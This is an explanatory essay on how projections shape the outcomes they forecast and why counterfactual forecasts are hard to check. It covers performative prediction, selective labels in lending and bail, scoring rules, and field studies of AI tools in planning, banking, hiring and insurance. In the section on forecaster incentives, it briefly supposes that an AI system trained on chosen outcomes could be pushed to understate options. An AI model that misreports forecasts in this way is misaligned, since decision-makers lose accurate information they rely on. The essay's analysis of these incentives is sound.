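An accuracy record can't show that the group had a choice between 0.2 and 0.8. If the tool publishes 0.2 every year and use is 0.2 every year, its record is perfect. Publishing 0.8 would have produced an equally perfect record, because use would then have been 0.8. The record would also be perfect if the clinic were unpopular and use were 0.2 whatever anyone published. The record contains outcomes only for the projections the group published. Small experiments don't help, because use would still be 0.2 after a projection of 0.3, which would make 0.2 look even better. Only a projection of 0.5 or more would uncover the alternative,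 and an analyst who had never seen use above 0.2 would expect that to be a bad mistake.

A projection about who should decide could confirm itself in the same way. If the board announces that waits will stay at five hours as long as the ward managers allocate beds, good managers may leave, and their departure may keep waits long.

Hospital predictions can help bring about the outcomes they predict, or help prevent them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts models that predict death with models that predict readmission. When a patient's predicted risk of death is high, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A high predicted risk of readmission can lead staff to arrange extra care, after which the patient stays well. If the models were judged only by whether their predictions came true, the first would look accurate because of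 deaths it may have helped cause, and the second would look inaccurate because staff acted on its warnings and prevented readmissions.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine learning researchers have a general version of this problem, which they call performative prediction. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as coming from a fixed source. Performative prediction replaces that source with a *distribution map*, written D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

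PR(θ) = the expected value of ℓ(θ; z), with z drawn from D(θ),

where z is one case, such as a patient, and ℓ is the model's error on it.

A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model would on the data it has produced. It is *performatively optimal* if its error on the data it produces is no higher than any other model's error would be on the data that other model would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never give a reason to change the model, even though a different model might have done better on the data it would have produced.

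The first clinic shows the difference between a stable prediction and an optimal one. Suppose the tool now gives every patient the same probability of attending, and its error is the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for attending and 0 for staying away. If the tool predicts 0.6, 60 percent attend and the error is 0.24. This prediction is stable because no other number would have a lower error if attendance stayed at 60 percent. But if the tool predicts 1, 80 percent attend and the error falls to 0.20. That prediction is optimal, even though it overstates attendance by 20 percentage points.

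Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts, *learning* and *steering*. Learning is the predictor's error on the existing data. Since 60 percent of patients attend in that data, predicting 1 for everyone gives an error of 0.40, which is very poor. Steering is the change in error that comes from deploying the predictor, which here changes patients' behaviour and lowers the error by 0.20. "Optimal" means only that the predictor makes the smallest errors. Steering patients towards more predictable behaviour could be good or bad for them.

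In the second clinic, predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 are both stable and optimal, with the same error of 0.16. The choice between them therefore has to depend on something other than accuracy, such as the starting guess, a manager's preference or a predictor design that favours one kind of outcome.

### Performative power

How much an organisation can steer people depends on more than its mathematics. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour or outcomes by changing its predictions or algorithm:

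P = the largest value, over every algorithm f in F, of (1/|U|) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of people affected, and F is the set of algorithms the firm could use. For each person u, z(u) is what they do now, and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm switched to f. The function dist measures the difference between the two, E averages over chance, and the sum runs over everyone in U. Performative power is therefore the largest average change per person that the firm could cause by switching algorithms.

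We can apply this to the clinics by treating each one as the only member of U and its rate of use as the data. In the first clinic, an analyst who publishes 0.6 could lower use by 0.3, the largest change available, by publishing zero instead. If projections must be accurate, the analyst's power falls to zero. In the second clinic, an analyst who publishes 0.2 could raise use by 0.6 by publishing 0.8 instead and remain perfectly accurate. Requiring accuracy therefore limits the analyst's power only when there is a single accurate projection.

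Hardt and colleagues then asked what reduces performative power. In their model, people change themselves to get a good result from an algorithm, as video makers might change their videos to win recommendations. Performative power, P, is at most 2 · L · Δγ, where Δγ is how much more the service is worth to people than their best alternative, and L converts the effort of changing into distance. If the alternative is just as good, Δγ is zero and so is the firm's power. When two firms offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power at equilibrium is also zero, because people can always move to the one that treats them better. A monopoly has the most power when it can tailor its decisions fully to each individual.

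The zero result depends on everyone being free to switch, and few people in an institution are. A hospital board can change vendors, at some expense, but a nurse or patient usually can't choose another bed-allocation tool. Buying two tools might also help less than the model suggests if both vendors build on the same AI system. Hardt and colleagues found that firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly. A shared system could have a similar effect without collusion, though they did not study that case.

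The same measure can be applied to real systems, including by auditors. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used it to study online search in *An engine not a camera*, which borrows MacKenzie's title. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before each page appeared, and sometimes left them unchanged. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all on Google. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, its share of clicks fell from 43 percent to 24 percent. Moving it down two places removed more than half of its clicks. On searches that normally showed a shopping box, adverts, boxes and a one-place demotion together reduced its clicks by 66 percent.

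Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. An engineer who judged rankings by clicks would have found support for several different ones, much as the clinic's analyst finds support for both 0.2 and 0.8. Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did there, so Google's order still carried some information. The researchers knew the participants or had contacted them personally, so the participants may not be typical. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK when a result was demoted by two places. The experiment is strong evidence that the order of results influences clicks, but people click quickly and at little risk. A board that spends an hour on a recommendation may be harder to influence.

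### Does belief in an AI prediction change choices?

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people change a choice merely because they believe an AI system has already predicted it. They ran four preregistered online studies based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in decision theory, with 1,305 participants.

Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The prediction was already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. Someone might still take only Box B if they thought of their choice as a sign of what the AI had predicted. No AI actually made any predictions, and participants received no information about the supposed AI's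 accuracy.

In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up a guaranteed dollar and took only Box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel determined the box's contents. In the second study, with 601 people, 42 to 45 percent did so with the AI and 15.3 percent with a random device. Across both studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Some participants first chatted with a GPT-4.1 chatbot instructed to make them feel understood and predicted, but this made no detectable difference.

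The reason for the effect is less clear. Participants in the second study guessed on average that the AI would be right about 62 percent of the time. Taking only Box B pays more on average only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, even for someone who treats their choice as a sign of the prediction. People who took one box and people who took both also reported much the same beliefs about the AI's accuracy. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they connected their action to the prediction at all.

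The fourth study, with 201 people, repeated the game for five rounds and showed participants the results. For half of them the "AI" always predicted one box, and for the other half it always predicted two. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation for much of the rise is that people in the second group kept finding Box B empty and learned to take the dollar in Box A as well. Either way, an observer who saw only the accuracy figures could have concluded that the AI was getting better at prediction.

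The third study compared AI with human experts by giving 303 people three imaginary situations, about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work. They chose to give up a sure benefit in 10.6 percent of cases with no prediction, 26.7 percent with an AI prediction and 36.6 percent with a human expert's. The comparison with no prediction is imperfect, because all three versions without a prediction also removed the rule that linked the reward to the person's expected choice. The AI and human expert versions both kept that rule, and the odds of giving up the benefit were 1.67 times higher with the human. Some participants said a human expert seemed a more appropriate source of prediction.

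These participants were not making predictions for an institution, and they had at most a few dollars at stake. Still, the results give no reason to think that predictions sway people more when they come from AI. The clinic's managers might cut its hours just as readily after reading a respected consultant's forecast.

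## Why counterfactual projections are hard to check

A projection can be impossible to check even if nobody reacts to it. Once the tool has taken over at the hospital, for example, nobody can observe how long waits would have been under the managers. Institutions that make the same kind of decision thousands of times have far more evidence, but they too see only the outcomes of the choices they made. To check whether a system that disagrees with them is right, they would need the outcomes of the choices they rejected.

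Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. A "label" in machine learning is a recorded outcome, and past decisions select which cases get one. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that named it, uses the example of bail, where a judge has to release a defendant before the court can learn whether that person will return. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a student consultant to a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI system would have refused an applicant whom the loan officers approved, but there were no such records when the system would have approved someone the officers refused.

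### A projected 42 percent fall in defaults

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of those 600 default. An AI system that reads the same applications afterwards would also have approved 600, and it projects 35 defaults among its choices, 42 percent fewer.

| Applicants | Lender | AI | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | Approves | Approves | 30 |
| 150 | Approves | Refuses | 30 |
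| 150 | Refuses | Approves | Unknown (the AI projects 5) |
| 250 | Refuses | Refuses | Unknown, but the same under both |

In the second row, 20 percent of the borrowers the AI would have refused defaulted, compared with 7 percent of those it would have kept, so it can tell risky borrowers from safe ones among the people the lender approved. The difficulty is in the third row, because the data don't show how many of those 150 people would have defaulted. The AI's total would be 30 defaults if none of them did and 180 if they all did, which is anywhere from half the lender's total to three times as many. The AI and the lender would tie if 30 of the 150 defaulted.

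The AI's figure of 5 implies that applicants the lender turned away would default half as often as those both the lender and the AI would approve. This could be true, since lenders do refuse good borrowers for bad reasons. But the loan officers may have refused some of these applicants because of something not recorded in the file, such as an evasive answer about a job.

D'Amour shows that the range widens with the number of people the staff refused and the AI would accept. An AI that swapped only 10 borrowers would be easy to check, but it could improve little on the staff's decisions. If the lender counts wrongful refusals as errors as well as defaults, the range doubles, because each of the 150 would either default, which is the AI's error, or repay, which is the lender's.

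The missing outcomes also protect loan officers, who hear about every bad loan they made but never about the good ones they turned down. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis notes that this imbalance may push decision-makers to act more harshly.

### Randomising the decision or the advice

The lender can check the projection most directly by approving some of the 150 at random. If it approves 50 and 10 default, the best estimate is that 30 of the 150 would default, which brings the AI's total to 60 and eliminates the projected fall. A cautious 95 percent range for the total is about 47 to 80, which is still wide but much narrower than 30 to 180. The experiment would leave the lender with ten bad loans. In a bail court, it would mean releasing people whom a judge thought dangerous, and few courts would agree to that.

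In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) left every decision to a judge and instead randomised whether the judge saw the advice. Their trial covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, and used the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. A formula turned the score into a recommendation either to demand cash bail or to release the arrestee without a deposit.

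This design can show whether the advice changed how many people the judge wrongly made pay bail, but not the number itself. Random assignment should give both groups about the same share of people who would behave well if released. If the judge releases three more of these people per hundred in one group, that group must have about three fewer of them per hundred facing needless bail.

The same reasoning works for loans. Suppose officers who see the AI's advice approve 620 of 1,000 applicants instead of 600, and defaults rise from 60 to 61. The net effect of the advice is 19 more good loans and one more bad one. The lender can work this out from its approval and default rates without knowing whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

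In Wisconsin, the judge's error rate was the same with the recommendation as without it. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases after seeing it and in 69.9 percent without seeing it. Only the 5.6 percentage point difference is evidence of reliance, so an auditor who looked only at the 75.5 percent would have greatly overestimated how much the judge relied on the recommendation.

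The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put bounds on how well it would have done. Those bounds were enough to show that, for failure to appear in court and for new violent crime, the score alone would have made significantly more errors than the judge. A large language model also did worse than the judge. These comparisons evaluate each decision against what the arrestee would do if released without bail. They don't show whether bail would have prevented the misconduct, which would take stronger assumptions to determine.

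The design also assumes that the advice affects the outcome only through the decision, and that one case does not affect another. The first assumption could fail if a judge tells an arrestee about a bad score and this changes what the arrestee does. Bed allocation breaks the second, because a bed that the tool gives to one patient is no longer free for the managers to give to the next. The hospital group would have to randomise whole hospitals, or alternate weeks, which would leave far fewer units to compare.

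### Lenient and strict judges

Many institutions already have some randomness that helps check projections, because cases go to whoever is on duty and some people are more lenient than others. Suppose a lender assigns applications at random to a lenient officer, who approves 800 of every 1,000, and a strict one, who approves 600. An analyst takes the lenient officer's 800 loans, whose outcomes are all on record, and removes the 200 that the AI rates riskiest. If 45 of the remaining 600 borrowers defaulted, compared with 60 of the strict officer's 600, the AI chose the extra refusals better than the strict officer did.

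This comparison has no missing data because the AI only removes loans that somebody made. But that also means it tests the AI together with the lenient officer, who had already screened out 200 people, perhaps using information that the AI lacks.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this kind of variation to study bail in New York City, where cases reach judges almost at random. They trained an algorithm on past cases to predict what defendants would do if released, and compared its choices with the judges'. In one policy simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime.

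The differences between judges are good evidence that the algorithm ranked many defendants by risk better than the judges did, but they aren't enough to establish the headline figures. To jail 41.9 percent fewer people, a court has to release people whom its judges jailed, and a simulation has to assume how those people would behave. Lenient judges' records help because they include some defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed, but no records show how defendants whom every judge would jail would behave if released.

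The judges may also have had goals other than preventing the outcome the algorithm predicted. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses "omitted payoffs bias" for the error that results when a model leaves out things decision-makers care about. Kleinberg and colleagues tested two goals the judges might have had, reducing violent crime and reducing racial inequity. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, and racial disparities could be reduced at the same time. This largely answers the objection for those two goals, but not for goals that the data don't reflect. The simulations also assume that courts follow the algorithm's recommendations, but judges often overruled recommendations after Kentucky's bail reform.

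These projections and the Wisconsin trial compared different things, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues held either jailing or crime fixed and estimated how much the other could improve. The Wisconsin formula was harsher than the judge. In cases where the judge did not see its recommendation, the formula recommended cash bail 36.5 percent of the time, while the judge imposed it 25.2 percent of the time. The formula's errors also tended to be recommendations for needless bail. A better threshold might have made the same score look better. Kleinberg and colleagues also used an algorithm trained on local cases, whereas the Wisconsin formula was a fixed scale.

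### Filling in the missing outcomes

When an institution can neither randomise nor compare similar decision-makers, it can try *off-policy evaluation*, estimating how one decision rule would have performed from data that another rule produced. The simplest estimator gives more weight to outcomes that were less likely to be observed. Suppose 100 applicants have the same income, debts and credit history on file. The lender approved 25 of them, and one defaulted. Each borrower had a one-in-four chance of approval and so counts as four applicants, giving an estimate of 4 defaults in 100.

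This takes two assumptions. The outcomes must be *missing at random*, meaning that among applicants with the same file, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay. A loan officer who used interviews to pick the best 25 would violate this, and the other 75 would be riskier than estimated. There must also be *overlap*, meaning that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. If the lender always refuses people with a recent bankruptcy, it has no outcomes from them to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption here, because the cases that experts find easiest to refuse never appear in the data. A model trained on the other cases can only extrapolate to these.

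Ben-Michael and colleagues use a *doubly robust* estimator, which also predicts each outcome with a model and then corrects the predictions using the weighted errors on cases with known outcomes. In large samples, this estimator is accurate if either the model or the weights are right. It does not solve the interview problem, because both the model and the weights use only what is in the file.

Another approach assumes that hidden differences exist but have limits. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) allows for private information that influenced past decisions and produces a range instead of a single figure. For the lender, an analyst might assume that refused applicants default at between one and three times the rate of approved applicants with similar files. If the AI's projection of 5 defaults in 150 was based on those approved applicants,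 the true number would be between 5 and 15, and the AI's total would be between 35 and 45. The total would reach 60 only if refused applicants defaulted at six times the rate of similar approved applicants, and loan officers could say whether they find that believable.

Regulators' evidence has the same gap. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their makers to document that accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that this documentation may systematically leave out the counterfactual outcomes that matter most for policy. They also show that a range is sometimes enough to act on. For particular measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes construct an algorithm that is more accurate than the current one for each of two groups, and no less fair, whatever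 the missing outcomes would have been.

### Conditional probabilities and causal effects

The methods above try to estimate a *causal effect*, which is how much an outcome would change if someone changed the decision. Many projections instead use a *conditional probability* or average, which describes outcomes in the cases where people happened to make a certain choice. Statisticians write the conditional version as P(Y | X) and the causal one as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside.

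Suppose the hospital group has tried the bed tool on some wards. Patients wait four hours on quiet wards and six on busy ones, whoever allocates the beds. Eight of the ten quiet wards adopted the tool but only two of the ten busy wards did, because busy staff had no time to learn it. The average wait is then

with the tool: (8 × 4 + 2 × 6) / 10 = 4.4 hours
without the tool: (2 × 4 + 8 × 6) / 10 = 5.6 hours.

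The tool has no effect on waits, so installing it everywhere would not shorten them, even though waits are 21 percent shorter on wards that have it. A system trained on these records could predict each ward's wait very well and still be wrong about whether the board would shorten waits by installing the tool everywhere. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that even people who favour giving risk models all the available data stress that an input can help predict an outcome without having any causal link to it.

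Projections about who should decide are especially prone to this error, because organisations choose when to hand decisions over. If companies that let software set their prices earn more, that may be because richer companies buy more software.

### The same projection with different comparisons

Even a correct causal estimate depends on a comparison that someone must choose. Suppose everything in the following table is true or a fair projection. The wait under the managers was five hours last year, after a bad winter, and they would probably have another winter like it.

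| Projected wait with the tool | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 hours next year | The managers next year: 5.0 hours | 12% fall |
| 4.4 hours next year | The managers' average over the past three years: 4.6 hours | 4% fall |
| 4.4 hours next year | Similar hospitals without the tool: 4.4 hours | No change |
| 4.4 hours next year | The managers with one more coordinator next year: 4.3 hours | 2% rise |
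| 4.8 hours in the third year | The managers in the third year: 4.9 hours | 2% fall |

A vendor could report the first row, and a ward manager could reply with the fourth, without either saying anything false. The rows differ in baseline, comparison group and horizon. If the tool and the coordinator cost about the same, the fourth row is the most useful for next year, because it compares two ways the board could spend the same money. For a three-year contract, the board would also need to know how the coordinator would affect waits in the later years. The three-year average describes the past, so it is a poor guide if conditions have changed.

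Someone also has to decide which outcomes to project. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) points out that a decision-maker who chooses them can miss something important, and cannot discover this later for the options not taken. The paper proposes having the expert choose the simplest set of outcomes that contains everything relevant to the decision, and develops ways to reward the expert for doing so. This could help a board that doesn't know what to ask. But it also gives the expert some control over the metric, which a board might prefer to keep for itself, so much depends on the reward working as intended.

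### Paying for accuracy

A board that can't check a projection can pay the forecaster for accuracy, but this may not make the forecaster honest. A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is *strictly proper* if forecasters expect to earn most by reporting exactly what they believe. Paying 1 minus the squared error is strictly proper for weather forecasts, but not for forecasts that determine which option the board tries.

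Suppose option A has a 0.6 chance of success and option B a 0.1 chance. The board takes whichever has the higher projected chance and scores only the forecast for that option, since it never sees the other outcome. A forecaster who reports honestly leads the board to choose A and expects

1 − (0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6²) = 0.76.

If the board chose B, the forecaster would expect

1 − (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.91,

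because an option that nearly always fails is easier to predict. The forecaster can therefore gain 0.15 by reporting 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. The board takes B, which fails nine times in ten, just as forecast. Nobody tries A, so nobody finds out that the forecast for A was a lie, and the forecaster's record looks excellent.

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed that decision-makers use betting markets to forecast the result of each option, then cancel the bets on the options they didn't take (he later based a system of government, futarchy, on this idea). Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that cancelling the bets removes the guarantee that honesty is a trader's best strategy. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a two-thirds chance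 of profit for solar and a two-fifths chance for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. An honest correction would make the company choose wind and earn the expert nothing, because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns a reward for the correction.

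Chen and colleagues prove that, in such a market, every option must have some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The payment for a forecast must then be divided by the chance that its option would be chosen. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

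In the example with A and B, the board could take the option with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent of the time. An honest forecaster now expects

0.9 × (0.76 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91 / 0.1) = 1.67.

The chances cancel out, so the forecaster can't gain by steering the board towards B. Reporting 0.05 for A would lower the expected payment to about 1.37. Randomising also fixes the selective labels problem, because the board sees some outcomes for both options.

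The drawback is that the board knowingly takes the worse option one time in ten, which lowers its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.55. It can take the worse option less often, but then the payments vary more. If B has a 1 percent chance of being chosen, a good forecast for B earns up to 100 instead of up to 10. The board also has to follow the draw when it picks the worse option, and the forecaster has to believe that it will. This may be tolerable for a website's layout or for small loans. A board making a one-time choice about who will run its beds can hardly give them to the side it believes is worse just to get honest forecasts, although it could first try both arrangements in randomly chosen hospitals. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) finds a similar conflict in a model where the decision-maker chooses the rule for approving proposals, and the rule that serves the decision-maker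 best destroys the incentive to be honest.

### Paying for results, and forecasters with a stake

A board that cares more about choosing well than about knowing every forecast can reward results instead. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an option and predicts its outcome. They show that rewarding any detail of the prediction beyond the option's expected value leads the expert to recommend options that are easy to predict. Their solution in effect gives or sells the expert shares in the project. An expert who receives a tenth of the benefit expects 0.06 from A and 0.01 from B, so the expert recommends A. If the board sells shares at a range of prices, the expert buys until the price exceeds what a share is worth, and that stopping point reveals the expected value of the recommended option. The board learns nothing reliable about the options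 the expert rejected or about how risky the recommended one is. With several experts, the board must not let any of them profit when the project does badly.

Another possibility is to make forecasters compete. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), at least two forecasters play a game in which one's gain is the other's loss, and the decision-maker takes the option with the most optimistic forecast. Understating A no longer helps, because a rival who reports 0.6 gets A chosen and then earns more for the better forecast. An easy option like B gives neither forecaster an advantage. The paper proves that the decision-maker picks the best option in every equilibrium, without randomising. However, the forecasters must be real rivals, because a vendor that supplied both would receive the same total payment whatever they reported.

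These results concern experts who respond to payments. Training an AI system only on the outcomes of options that people chose might create a similar pressure, but the proofs do not show that any system in use has understated an option for this reason.

Forecasters may also care which option wins. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that compensate such experts for what they lose when the decision goes the other way. The vendor of the hospital's bed tool is one of these experts, since it gets the contract only if the board chooses the tool over the managers. To keep the vendor honest, the board would have to offer enough to offset the value of the contract.

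## What happened when organisations used AI projections

A board that can neither check a projection nor pay for an honest one still has to decide how far to follow it. In a few field studies and lawsuits about organisations in that position, control over decisions sometimes moved to whoever held the projection or set the targets based on it, and sometimes people ignored the advice.

### Two planning bodies and one simulation

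Since 1962, US law has required every urban area of more than 50,000 people to have a metropolitan planning organization. These public bodies make long-range plans for matters such as transport and zoning. Their planners need local politicians and the public to accept their proposals, so much of their influence comes from explaining what a plan would do.

Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, compared two of these bodies in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, a simulation that uses machine learning to project a policy's effects 20 years ahead. It covers where households choose to live, how jobs and families change, what developers build, land prices and traffic, with results for individual parcels of land. The study is based on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, some of it of planners and modellers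 at work.

Ocean's planners made their projections as detailed as they could. They told the public that the data were fine-grained and the methods sophisticated, and they showed the results in 3D graphics. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026), Leavell recalls that Ocean's experts talked about the projections in terms of "this will happen". Members of the public became emotionally immersed in the pictures and began to confuse them with the region's actual future. The planners ended up presenting plans to people who "neither understood nor cared about" what planners were for.

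More convincing projections weakened the planners who presented them, because the planners' authority came from interpreting forecasts, such as saying which parts deserved trust and what might turn out differently. Once a projection looked complete, there seemed to be nothing left to interpret. Leonardi and Leavell call this *artificial certainty*, the illusion that people can know complex future outcomes for sure. The software contributed to it by giving highly speculative scenarios the same polish and apparent precision as more reliable ones.

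The case also complicates Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, in which a superior always knows whether she is informed and defers to her subordinate when she is not. Ocean's audience stopped deferring to the planners because it felt informed, although it knew little more than before about how the region would develop.

Mountain's planners used UrbanSim alongside other tools and held back much of what it could show, preferring ordinary charts and graphs. One planner said that regional policy needed a balance between detail and the big picture, and a modeller said that officials who received too many technical details would "skim it and trash it". The planners asked people what kind of region they wanted and ran the models in a separate process, with little public involvement. People at Mountain treated the projections as abstract aids to discussion and still relied on the planners to turn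 their hopes into a plan.

Leonardi and Leavell conclude that experts keep their authority and preserve useful uncertainty by qualifying what an AI system's output appears to show. They distinguish representations *of* the future, which people take as descriptions of what will happen, from representations *for* the future, which help people decide what to do.

It is less clear that Mountain's approach was better for the public. UrbanSim's developer advertises the opposite approach in *Smarter Urban Development with AI*, which offers analytics for everyone, with "no PhD, programming, or GIS skills required" (GIS is mapping software). Porter's defence of numbers supports this approach, since outsiders who can see the figures need not take an expert's word. A resident who wanted to know what a plan would do to her own street might well have preferred Ocean's maps. Mountain's planners kept their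 authority partly by limiting what the public saw and took part in, and other experts might do the same just to protect their own position.

Ocean's residents could look at every parcel, but few of them would have known to question the assumptions about households, developers and land prices that the results depended on. Some of the control the planners lost therefore went to whoever had set those assumptions. A planning body could show the public all the detail and also how the projection changes under other assumptions. Neither Ocean nor Mountain seems to have made this its main approach.

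Both bodies used the same software, so the comparison is good evidence that the tool alone doesn't determine who gains authority. It doesn't show that presentation style caused the difference, because the two regions may also differ in politics, growth and staff. The causation could also run the other way, since planners who felt ignored might have used 3D graphics to get attention, while those the public already trusted could rely on plain charts. A stronger test would randomly assign presentation styles to many planning bodies, or follow one body as it changed its style.

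The study also judges the two approaches mainly by what happened to the planners' authority. Leonardi and Leavell report that the weakening of that authority at Ocean hindered effective decisions. But nobody knows which region planned better, because a 20-year projection takes 20 years to check. The fieldwork is also several years old, since the journal received the paper in September 2023. UrbanSim produced pictures and figures that somebody had to explain, whereas a current AI system could also answer the public's questions about them. That might leave planners with less to do, or it might make the uncertainty easier to see if the system described it accurately.

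### Experts who had to explain decisions they did not make

Unlike the planners at Ocean and Mountain, the experts studied in *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) could not choose how to use their software. Senior managers at a German bank, a plant-breeding company and a consumer goods firm had each handed a decision to an AI tool that the experts could not easily overrule. The experts still had to explain the tool's decisions to the people who depended on them ("clients" in the study). *'Let Me Explain'* examines what authority the experts could keep over their clients after a rule change had moved formal authority.

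Loan consultants at the bank, which has about 135,000 employees, used to decide who got a loan and on what terms, within standard rules. In 2017 management told them to enter the customer's data and click "make a decision". If the tool refused the loan, it produced a page of reasons, which often baffled the consultants. One consultant could not see why an applicant with an above-average income and no debts was listed as having an "unstable financial situation".

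Many consultants hid the page by keeping the screen turned away from the customer, and gave their own reasons, such as a new income threshold due to inflation. In one meeting the researchers observed, a consultant blamed a bad credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about. Consultants did this to show that they still mattered, and one feared "rationalizing myself out of the equation".

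The consultants' made-up explanations left many customers unconvinced, and some planned to try another bank. Customers seldom argued, because they assumed that the consultant knew best. Most applied for a loan only once every few years, so the consultants rarely heard what was wrong with their explanations and kept giving them. By 2025 the bank's managers worried that customers would see no point in a bank with branches and personal advisers. The made-up reasons also left customers worse off by giving them nothing useful to correct or appeal against.

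Seed sorters at a plant-breeding company judged seeds by eye and hand, choosing among 150 sorting parameters, until the company introduced machines that scanned each seed and sorted it immediately. The sorters then loaded and cleaned the machines. When supply chain managers asked why a batch had failed, the sorters would blame the seeds' colour, whether or not colour was the cause.

But these managers dealt with the sorters repeatedly, and they complained that "colour" did not help them decide which country should get which batch. The sorters began studying the machines' images, worked out which patterns might mean slow or uneven growth, and ran small research projects to compare the images with results in the field. Weekly meetings followed, then training sessions where sorters taught managers to read the images. Managers came to depend on the sorters when a buyer complained. The sorters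 never got the sorting decision back, but they gained influence over where seeds went and whether buyers got refunds.

Recruiters at the consumer goods firm had little authority even before the AI tool, because senior managers thought they knew better who would do well in their departments and often dismissed the recruiters' picks. When the tool took over the first selection in 2018, recruiters displayed its personality scores prominently because the scores looked objective. Managers were impressed for a while, then asked what a score of 59 meant. Recruiters spent four months with the developers designing a report that compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions. Managers started asking those questions and citing the scores when they disagreed about a candidate.

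The recruiters had gained some control over the metric. They chose the comparison groups and wrote the descriptions that went with each score, but the report looked as if the tool had produced all of it. Managers who thought they were hearing objective data were also following the recruiters' judgement. Mayer and colleagues suspect that this will eventually hurt recruiters, because nobody will credit them for expertise that seems to come from software, but the fieldwork ended too early to tell.

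Mayer and colleagues explain the differences between the firms by two features of the relationship between experts and clients. Experts with clients who valued their knowledge hid the AI's output at first, while those with clients who doubted their knowledge showed it off. Only experts who met the same clients repeatedly learned to give better explanations. The second point fits the evidence well, since the sorters and the loan consultants began with the same tactic but only the sorters had clients who kept complaining.

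The difference in feedback may matter as much. Seed sorters heard from buyers whether the seeds were good, so they could find out when to believe the machine. One admitted that it sometimes turned out to be right when he had disagreed with it. The bank's consultants never learned whether a refused customer would have repaid, so they could not find out when to believe their system.

The recruiters relied on the AI's output because people already doubted them. Ocean's planners may have done so for the same reason, which is another reason for caution about Ocean. But the study compares only three firms, and the researchers had each collected data on one firm separately before they noticed the common pattern.

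### Projected lengths of stay at UnitedHealth

The strongest allegations about a projection replacing human judgement in a decision come from an American court case about nH Predict, a tool that estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The company naviHealth uses it to help manage care for members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide federal Medicare benefits. naviHealth started this work for UnitedHealth in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought the company in May 2020.

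In their *Amended Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and other patients allege that the companies used nH Predict to cut off care. The plaintiffs say staff had to keep stays within 1 percent of the length the tool projected, and that the companies disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. *Barrows et al v. Humana Inc* (2024), a separate lawsuit, makes the same allegation about Humana, another insurer that worked with naviHealth.

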